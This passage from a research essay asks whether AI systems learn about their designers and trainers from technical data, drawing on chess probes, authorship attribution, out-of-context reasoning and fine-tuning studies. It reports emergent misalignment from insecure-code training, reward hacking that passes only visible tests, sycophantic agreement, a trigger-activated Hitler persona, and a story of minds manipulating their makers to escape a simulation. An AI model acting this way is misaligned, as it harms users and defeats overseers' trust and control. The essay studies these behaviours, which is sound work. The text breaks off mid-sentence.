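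A system without a model of humans might still be able to assume a positive $\beta$, since that assumption is not specific to people. A system that plans its own moves contains a planner that seeks reward instead of avoiding it, and it could suppose that its designer works the same way. A protein predictor that never plans has no such example to copy. Assuming a positive $\beta$ would not let either system correct for specifically human errors, such as those people make in the Linda problem. A system relying on this assumption would probably infer its designer's goals well where she chooses sensibly and go wrong where she makes the mistakes that people typically make.

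### A wrong list of options

An observer who is right about someone's competence can still be wrong about what she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one she noticed. A robot assumes that she also considered a cheaper packet with a dull wrapper and more peanuts, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

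The researchers tested errors of this kind in four gridworlds with patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from her own list, and the robot interpreted the route using a different list. They measured regret against a robot that used the right list, so regret could be negative if the error happened to help. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

| The robot's list | Best route is on | Mean regret | Worst case |
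|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | both lists | 0.04 | |
| Adds routes she didn't have | both lists | −0.04 | |
| Does both | both lists | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | only the robot's | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Does both | only the robot's | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Swapping the two lists turns a case from either of the first two rows into a case from the other, with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero whenever the person would choose the same route from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

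The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case both of her routes were long and full of lava, and she picked the one with slightly less. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. If the robot believes this, more demonstrations of the same kind will only make it more certain.

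The researchers drew those lists at random, which is not how people's options arise. They also tried one realistic case, in which the person took "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so she did not consider it. She instead demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

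They suggest that a robot should err towards too long a list and fall back on some safe behaviour if a person does something that isn't on it. But a longer list can include near-duplicate options, which weaken the inference, as they did in the lawn example.

The protein system's guess about which tasks were available is a list of this kind. A designer with medical aims might be able to get data only from an archive of plant proteins, none of which bear on disease. If her system assumes that she could choose from the whole catalogue, then after two tasks it will assign a 98% probability to her having no medical aims.

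### Hypotheses that never come up

Evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, so a system with no concept of disease can't conclude that its designer wants to cure one. It could still predict quite well which proteins she will send next.

Something similar happens in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a neural network on the orbits of planets and then checked whether it had learned Newton's laws. They report that it predicted the orbits very accurately, but when they used it to predict the forces, the law behind its answers made no sense. It produced a different wrong law for each planetary system, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news article on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's. More data may not fix this. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which looks for the cause, notes that the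 forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the opposite case, that a powerful enough reasoner could reconstruct its makers from very little. On an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. The first 4.2 million bits form a picture. People study it for ten years before the next one arrives, and by the third they have a fairly good theory of the physics of another universe. Much later, the pictures show creatures moving their tentacles to teach the word for "rock". People infer that the senders are not very bright and guess how they evolved. They then work out how to manipulate the senders and escape what they now believe is a simulation.

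Yudkowsky accepted that there are limits to what data can establish, but argued that they are far higher than people imagine. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about anything it doesn't correlate with. The ideal reasoner in the story's argument uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight and updates by Bayes' rule. Such a reasoner would never lack the concept of disease, because it considers every computable concept from the start. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

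In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that a webcam can show that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract one another. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on them about ten billion times harder. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses would require an invisible object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, which makes that explanation less simple. Physicists separated these theories with equipment built to isolate one variable at a time. Extra frames of the same apple soon add almost nothing. titotal also revealed that the two pictures in the post, an apple and some grass, were computer-generated, so nothing in either depended on relativity.

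The disagreement is partly about what was claimed. titotal argued that relativity would not look *likely* after a few frames, while the story says only that it would be one of the hypotheses under consideration. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a kilobyte and a photograph contains much more, so the number of bits doesn't rule out considering them. But a hypothesis that predicts pixels must also describe a camera, an apple and a planet, which take many more bits than the laws of physics. Computation is a separate obstacle, because Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky himself was willing to bet that nobody would ever come close to using sensory data efficiently.

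Some recent attempts test a milder version of the claim. 张 describes a language model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained only on material from before 1900. Given a description of the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics without following the reasoning. Another team's model, which was supposed to contain no information from after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because misdated documents had got into its training data.

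The claim in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that language models are structurally incapable of inventing explanations now looks too strong. Zahavy bases it on relativity, arguing that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, so he must have invented an explanation and deduced its consequences. But in May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős's that had stood for 80 years. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it built on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

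Even if the story is right about physics, its step from physics to psychology is harder to defend. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, but many kinds of mind could evolve under them. The people in the story also start out knowing a lot about minds, including their own and how minds evolve, and the aliens are trying to teach them. A system that gets only protein sequences has neither advantage. But it might get millions of tasks instead of three frames, and its designer chose each one for a reason.

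### Predicting choices without knowing goals

These limits affect the four kinds of knowledge about people differently. Ambiguous rewards limit what a system can learn about what this designer wants and what people want in general. It can still predict choices in familiar settings, because rewards count as ambiguous only when they lead to the same observations.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to how people think and make mistakes, since it leaves the planner as undetermined as the reward. But it assumes an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. Such an observer has a nearly complete human model in the sense that matters here, and the theorem shows only that the observer can't divide it into goals and errors without further assumptions.

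A wrong list of options mainly distorts inferences about what one designer wants. The robot in the supermarket will correctly predict that the shopper buys the flashy peanuts again next week, but it will be wrong if somebody hands her the plain packet.

A missing concept can block any of the four, but it interferes least with learning how the system's makers judge its work. Every mark a grader gives is direct evidence of what she accepts. If a mathematician checks a system's proofs and tends to skim anything over ten pages, the system can learn that she accepts long proofs without knowing why she skims them.

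## Do systems trained on technical material learn about people without being asked to?

The limits above concern what a system could infer in principle. Researchers have also examined what trained systems actually learn from material such as chess games, program code, molecules and solar cells. Most of these experiments looked for simple facts about the people behind the data, such as how well somebody plays chess or who wrote a program, and none looked for knowledge of a designer.

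Data can contain information about people that a system doesn't learn, and a system can learn that information without using it. If researchers can train a classifier to name a program's author from the code, the code contains information about who wrote it. To find out whether a different system has learned this information, they usually train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the system's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input) as its input. They then compare the results with those of a probe trained on an untrained system. To find out whether the system uses the information, they change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

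### Player skill in a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each game was a text record of its moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ...", and the models learned only to predict the next character. They received neither the rules of chess nor the players' Elo ratings, which measure strength. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

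Estimating skill helps with this task because strong and weak players make different moves. Suppose strong players find the best move 80% of the time and weak players 40%, and half the players are strong. A model that ignores skill can at best give the best move a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the player will find it. Knowing the player's skill lowers the average to 0.85 bits. The model can estimate skill from earlier moves. If a player has found the best move eight times out of ten, the odds that she is strong are $2^8 \times (1/3)^2$, or about 28 to 1. In the Boltzmann rule, this corresponds to estimating her $\beta$.

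Karvonen first trained a linear probe, which works from a weighted sum of the activations, to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35. It was wrong by 150 points on average. A probe on a network with random weights was wrong by only 215, because most of the ratings were between 1550 and 1900 and a guess near the middle is never far off. Karvonen therefore set an easier task that separates the models better, which was to say whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probes were right this often:

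| Model | After training | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

A probe can extract some information about skill even from an untrained network with random weights, because the network preserves some of the information in the game record. The difference of about 20 percentage points between the trained and untrained networks is the evidence that training taught the models to estimate skill.

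To test whether the estimate affects the moves, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a skill vector, which Karvonen added to the model's activations or subtracted from them while it played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. The models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. Their win rates were:

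| | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The gains after random moves are the best evidence that the models use the skill estimate. Twenty random moves make a game look as if terrible players played it, and a model that predicts their next moves will play terribly too. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector restored much of the lost ability, which an arbitrary change to the network would be unlikely to do. Subtracting the vector made the models play worse, but this is weaker evidence because many other changes to a network would also do that.

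People do not open chess games with random moves, yet the probe still grouped games that began this way with those of weak human players. The probe could give only two answers, but the result suggests that the model represents the quality of play, whether or not a human produced it. This is a very limited model of people. It falls under knowledge of how people think and make mistakes, and includes nothing about what they want beyond winning at chess.

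### Ratings and personal style

Some later chess models receive the players' ratings directly. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games to predict each move, how long the player would think about it, and when the player would resign. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, one version of Allie matched its opponents' strength to within 49 rating points on average. Allie was designed solely to imitate people, so it isn't an example of unrequested learning, but it shows how much a model can learn about human behaviour from game records.

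In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside such a model when its stated rating changes. They studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a person with a given rating would make. They selected positions in which it predicted a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones, then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

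So Maia-2's activations still represented the threat when it imitated a weak player who would miss it. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating. They also amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%.

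*Playing Dumb* is about knowledge of chess, but its result also makes it harder to show that a system knows little about people. A system can behave as if it lacks information that it has, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of ignorance. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined how the stated rating affects the choice of forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. It found that the layers responsible for choosing a fork were slightly deeper in the network, on average, after each of 18 increases in the rating.

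Game records can also identify individuals. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a model that could pick out a player from thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy, given 100 of that player's games. Openings make this easier because many people play the same ones repeatedly. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) used models fitted to individual players to identify them among 400 candidates. Accuracy ranged from 98.3% with every move of 100 games to 11% with ten games and no opening moves. Using only blunders raised accuracy slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, which suggests that people's mistakes are at least as distinctive as their good moves.

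Both systems learned from records labelled with the players' names, so they show that the records contain information that identifies players. They don't show whether a model like Karvonen's learns to recognise individuals. Doing so could improve its predictions, since the models fitted to individuals were typically 4–5% more accurate on their own player than on others. But it processes one game at a time, far fewer than the 100 games these systems needed.

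### An agent that tracks somebody's anger

In the chess experiments, people produced everything the models learned from. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) instead put a simulated person in the agent's environment. The agent earned reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, the person became angry and started taking apples from it, and the agent lost reward. A second button switched on an electric fence that would scare the person away. The fence reduced the agent's reward at every step until the person was scared away, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the person became angry.

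The reward had no term for the person's feelings. To test whether the agent had learned to track them, Wichers trained classifiers to detect states in which the person was angry or had been scared off by the fence. Some classifiers received the activations in the agent's last hidden layer, and others received the image of the environment that the agent saw.

Wichers scored them by the area under the curve (AUC). A classifier gives each state a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen contented state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen angry one. Ten states of each kind make 100 pairs, and an AUC of 0.93 means the classifier orders about 93 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for a positive answer changes.

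Wichers also trained agents that lost nothing when the person took apples. The results were:

| Classifier's input | Anger costs the agent reward | Anger costs it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the layer | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Single best activation | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Image | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The image gave similar results in both environments, so the person's anger was about equally visible to both kinds of agent. The agents' activations did better than the image only when anger affected the reward. This also rules out the explanation that any trained network produces convenient features. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, did even worse, at 0.60, although a person could count the apples in its reconstructions.

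The agent computes its activations from the image, so they can't contain more information about the person than the image does. But the information is easier to extract from the activations, which mattered a lot here because each classifier had only 50 labelled examples. With enough examples, a classifier working from the image might well be just as accurate.

It is also unclear how much the agent had learned about a person. The simulated person got angry when the agent had taken too many apples, and an agent could treat that like a machine that confiscates apples above some limit. The agent needed to anticipate the anger to time the fence well, but this is only indirect evidence that it used the activations, because Wichers didn't edit them to see whether its behaviour changed. Agents that had no reason to care about the person also had some information about them, since 0.79 is far above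 guessing.

Wichers saw this learning as an opportunity and proposed turning the classifier into a new reward function, training the agent further on it, and repeating the process. The same tendency would be a problem in a system whose designers wanted it to know little about people.

### Identifying who made the data

Researchers build many collections of test questions by paying a small number of crowd workers to write them online. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three such collections using BERT, a language model already trained on human text. A single worker had written 24% of the examples in one of them, a collection of science questions called OpenBookQA.

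BERT could learn to recognise the most prolific workers from their writing. Geva and colleagues measured this with F1, which is 1 when a classifier identifies all of a worker's examples and attributes no one else's to them. F1 was 0.8 for the most prolific worker in OpenBookQA and between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday questions. In MNLI, a much larger collection of sentence pairs, it was below 0.5. They trained BERT on the workers' identities for this test, so the results show only that the information was in the text.

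Another experiment tested whether a model would use such information when nobody labelled it. Geva and colleagues trained BERT only to answer the questions, then tested it on questions by workers whose writing it had not seen. In OpenBookQA, its accuracy on groups of less prolific workers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random questions. To check whether new workers' questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues also moved up to 30% of a prolific worker's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed in MNLI, perhaps because that dataset has about 400,000 examples and no worker dominates it as much.

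BERT had therefore learned habits of particular workers and used them to answer questions. But it may not have represented the workers as people. For example, if one worker's wrong answers are usually shorter than her right ones, a model can use that pattern without representing that one person wrote them all.

Language models can also identify programmers from their code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models one sample of each programmer's code and asked who had written a new file. The models were right 65% of the time among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7% among 686 Java programmers. The samples came from projects with a single contributor, so two files by the same person may also have shared a subject or software libraries. Choi and colleagues also cite an earlier system, trained for this task, that identified 94% of 1,600 programmers.

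Style is harder to detect when a problem has few good solutions. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, found that attribution mistakes were concentrated in very short pieces of code and where programmers had converged on the same idioms. They offer this as the reason accuracy on solutions to programming puzzles was 64% in C++ and 94% in C#. But their data had 142 authors in C++ and only four in C#, which makes guessing much easier in C#. Still, the finding about idioms suggests that a purely technical answer reveals less about its author when the problem determines most of the answer.

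The problems chemists choose can help identify them. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) describes a classifier trained to predict who made a molecule from its structure. The training data came from ChEMBL, a database of published experiments on how molecules affect proteins, and each molecule was credited to its paper's authors. With 1,815 candidates, the correct author was among the classifier's top five guesses 60% of the time. Chemists keep returning to the same building blocks and target proteins, so a molecule's structure also carries information about task choice, as in the protein example.

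Blevins and Quigley then predicted whether each molecule would affect a given protein. A model given the protein and the classifier's guesses about the author reached an AUC of 0.652, and one given the protein and the molecule's structure reached 0.656. The guesses were almost as useful as the structure, but this doesn't show that the structure-based model uses information about the author. The guesses also contained a lot of chemical information, since simple classifiers could reconstruct most of the sampled structural features from them alone.

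*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) reports a similar test on five tasks in materials science. Jablonka first predicted the author, journal and year of publication for each material from its chemistry, then predicted the material's properties from those guesses. This method was 90.0% accurate at classifying whether a perovskite, a type of material used in solar cells, was among the most efficient 10%, compared with 89.9% for a model that used the chemistry directly. However, a model that always answered "no" would also be about 90% accurate. For the wavelength of light-emitting molecules, using the publication guesses was more accurate than always predicting the average but less accurate than using the chemistry. For battery capacity, it was no more accurate than always predicting the average.

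Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, came closer to measuring whether models use information about the source of their data. They trained models to predict the efficiency of solar cells without telling them which publication or institution each cell came from. They then varied whether the training set included other cells from the same source as the test cells, while excluding duplicates and keeping the size of the set fixed. Including cells from the same publication reduced the average error by 0.215 percentage points of efficiency, and including cells from the same institution reduced it by 0.106. These effects are small compared with the average error of about 3 points. They may have little to do with people, because cells from one laboratory also share equipment, materials and methods.

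### Does a system learn only what helps it?

Systems may learn about people when doing so improves their score on the data they receive, which would explain most of these results. Knowing a player's skill helps Karvonen's models predict moves, recognizing anger helps Wichers's agent keep its apples, and knowing a worker's habits helps BERT answer her questions. Wichers's experiment is the cleanest test because it changed how useful the information was while leaving it almost equally visible.

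*Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern across 14 embedding models, which turn programs into lists of numbers that software can compare to find related programs. The study measured how often a program's ten nearest matches included a solution to the same problem in another programming language, and how often they included another program by the same author. Models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other, with a correlation of −0.93. CodeR found the same problem 99.6% of the time and the same author 48.1% of the time, while the figures for Llama-Embed-8B were 14.2% and 97.3%.

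This fits the pattern, since an author's habits don't help a model match programs by what they do. But the models differ in many other ways. The test of function also required matching programs across languages, so a model that groups programs by language would fail it regardless of what it encodes about authors. When Sun and colleagues instead trained probes to recover the type of algorithm and the author, the correlation was only −0.47, which could be chance with 14 models.

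The probes also show that author information persists even where it is least useful. Each probe chose among 50 programmers, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time, but the average F1 across programmers ranged from about 0.42 to 0.99.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, give more direct evidence against the simple pattern. They trained a network to predict a Yelp review's star rating, which had almost no statistical relationship with who wrote the review. A classifier given the network's last-layer activations still identified which of 137 people wrote the review 33% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common author. Using a network trained to classify faces as male or female, a classifier identified which of 500 people was pictured 34% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

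Those comparisons are with guessing, but Karvonen's control shows that even an untrained network passes on some of what is in its input, so beating guessing doesn't prove that a network learned anything about people. In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov retrained the gender classifier to recognise individuals, using 2% to 10% as much data as in its original training. It beat a network trained from scratch on the same faces by 7 to 15 percentage points, so learning to classify gender had taught it something that helped it tell people apart. Song and Shmatikov suggest that complex data lead networks to learn general features, which are useful for many purposes besides the intended one.

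How useful information is for a task predicts how well a system will learn it and how easy it will be to extract. It doesn't predict everything the system encodes, because a feature that helps with the task may also carry information about people that doesn't help.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. It had no human moves to predict, so it would have gained nothing from estimating how well a person plays. Researchers have still found familiar chess concepts in its activations. People and AlphaZero can both learn such concepts because the concepts help win games, so a system can share our concepts without having learned anything about us.

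The same is true of random play. Karvonen's work built on experiments that trained a language model on Othello games whose moves a program had picked at random. The model learned to represent the board, but no player in those games was better than any other, so it had no differences in skill to estimate. Self-play does involve better and worse players, because early versions of the program are weak. A system trained this way might learn to recognise bad moves, but they would be the mistakes of a half-trained network, which need not resemble those of a human beginner.

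## Do language models infer what their trainers want from narrow tasks?

A chess model learns to estimate players' skill because the estimate helps it predict their moves. Language models start with far more information about people because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about programmers, teachers and AI companies. Researchers can train such a model on a narrow task to test whether it draws conclusions from the task, but this doesn't test whether a system trained on no human writing could work out the same things about people.

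Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a relatively small set of examples.

### Facts that no example states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many training examples, none of which states it, and then uses the fact to answer a different kind of question without seeing the examples again. They were interested in this ability because a model might reconstruct a dangerous fact from remaining hints even after every document that states it has been deleted.

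In one of their tasks, each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a meaningless label, such as City 50337. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the distances included some random error. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples about five such places. When asked which city a label stood for, the models were right 56% of the time. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Distances contain no information about food, so the models must have connected the hidden city with what they had learned about it in earlier training. The protein system would need to connect its sequences with disease in the same way.

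Another task is closer to task choice because the evidence was a proportion. Each model learned to predict flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. An observer needs at least 122 flips to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" more probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues could use these probabilities to identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

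If a designer picks disease proteins 90% of the time instead of 25%, the difference should be much easier to detect than a slight increase in a coin's bias. However, the coin models had to predict the flips. A protein model has to predict each protein's shape, and predicting which protein comes next doesn't help with that, so its training is less likely to teach it the proportion of disease proteins.

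GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They still thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but models have improved a lot since. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe the behaviour they were being fine-tuned to produce. This is closer to knowing what a trainer wants, although a model could describe its behaviour correctly without knowing why it was trained that way.

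### Insecure code, and the same code for a class

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes when users asked for ordinary programming help. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect, where training on narrow bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour, is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming.

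The researchers also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later used again:

| Dataset | What users ask for | What the model learns to write | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | ordinary programming help | insecure code | yes |
| Secure | the same help | secure code | no |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | the same insecure code | no |

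The insecure and educational datasets contain identical answers, so the difference between the models trained on them must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, a model can explain the answer without assuming bad intentions.

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the trainers want a harmful assistant rather than a careless one. Trainers who want a harmful assistant answer an ordinary request with insecure code 90% of the time, and trainers who want a careless one do so 30% of the time. Each insecure answer then triples the odds, and ten of them bring the odds to about 59 to 1. But if the users asked for insecure code, both kinds of trainer would supply it equally often, and the odds would stay at 1 to 999.

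These experiments changed the requests and the answers, so they did not test whether a model would draw conclusions from the choice of programming problems alone, when the requests are ordinary and the answers are good.

The educational control data also caused some misalignment, which plain questions mostly missed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this data and asked them eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The models gave almost no misaligned answers, but when the researchers presented the same questions as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either phrasing. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

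The GPT-4.1 models seem to have learned some of the broader misconduct, but to have tied it to requests that resemble the training data. They gave a teacher sexist answers, which we would not expect if they had learned only that teachers sometimes need flawed code.

Training on a mix of good and bad examples had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone who was bored on a road trip.

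### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether adding a sentence to the training examples could change what a model learns from them. The sentence asks for or describes the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers remove it after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The trained model also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without that sentence, the resulting model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. Adding a sentence about capitals instead had the reverse effect.

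In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the sentence about Spanish only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

They then tried the method on emergent misalignment. Training with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code and by two other datasets. The models still wrote insecure code without being told to, so the sentence had limited how broadly the models generalized from the training. A more specific sentence, which told the model that its code often contained subtle errors, also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

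*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied training data with flaws that developers might fail to notice. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning the expected value. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Ordinary training on this data taught the model to cheat in the same way. The researchers then repeated the training with an added sentence asking for code that would pass only the visible test. With two of the four versions of this sentence, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated sentences, such as one about avoiding the programming language C#, worked much less well.

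In a second experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored lower. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. After ordinary training, the model relied on mentions of ambience and was less accurate. Telling it during training to give reviews that mentioned ambience higher scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. A sentence that named the wrong feature, such as shoe size, recovered much less.

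Small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling a model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution to a maths problem was correct helped stop it from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. Telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct was much less effective.

### Inferring wishes or strengthening a character

One explanation for these results is that the model infers how its trainers want it to behave. Another is that it can already imitate many characters from human writing, such as a careful programmer or a saboteur, and training strengthens whichever one fits the examples. The second explanation doesn't require the model to represent its trainers.

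The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the same arithmetic applies to both. In the calculation above, each insecure answer tripled the odds that the trainers wanted harm. If a model's behaviour is a weighted mixture of characters, the same answer could triple the weight of a saboteur relative to a careless programmer. If the user had asked for insecure code, the answer would leave those weights unchanged, since both characters would comply. So the difference between the insecure and educational datasets doesn't favour either explanation.

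Tan and colleagues offered an account of inoculation that doesn't require any inference about trainers. Training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. In the simplest case, where the model either shows a behaviour or doesn't, the push towards the behaviour is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A sentence that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.95 therefore reduces the push to about a nineteenth of what it was. Without much of a push, the model has little reason to become more malicious in general.

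Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of five cases, sentences that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen programming experiment, none of the sentences made the model cheat before training, but several still worked as inoculations. That model had never learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so during fine-tuning, and so come to treat cheating as something to do only on request.

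Tan and colleagues also taught a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. It gives no reason for using Spanish and doesn't mention what anybody wants, so the effect doesn't seem to require an inference about trainers. But a similar sentence about Alice, who answered in capitals, was less effective.

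The effect of training on odd tastes is also easier to explain by a change of character. Tan and colleagues found that one of the datasets that caused emergent misalignment contained only unpopular opinions about art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular opinions did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggested that the model perceived malign intent in the unpopular ones. But the model may have become contrarian, which explains the result at least as well, since hardly anyone would conclude from a taste in music that a trainer wanted dangerous advice.

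Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues provides the clearest evidence against the idea that models carefully infer what their trainers want. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for the same unusual format. When a question asked for that format, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

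Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying nearly eliminated this in most of the models, as long as the instruction was absent at test time. But in some of them, an instruction at test time never to adopt an unexpected character made the model adopt the Hitler persona again. These models seem to have responded partly to the words the two instructions share, whereas a model that understood what its trainers wanted would treat an instruction and its opposite differently.

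### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that tracks what people want should change its behaviour when it learns more about their wishes, while a model with a strengthened character should behave much as before. Højmark and colleagues tested this by teaching OpenAI's o3 model invented facts about its grader and developer, as in the promise-breaking experiment described earlier.

The first attempts taught the model about only one party at a time, and failed because the model inferred one party's wishes from another's. The researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from invented documents that European law preferred a particular style of code, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A system might make the same sort of inference about a designer, but here the model did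 not have to work out who the parties were, and the documents stated the preference outright.

Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two parties opposite preferences and then swapped them. For a behaviour $f$, they measured the gap

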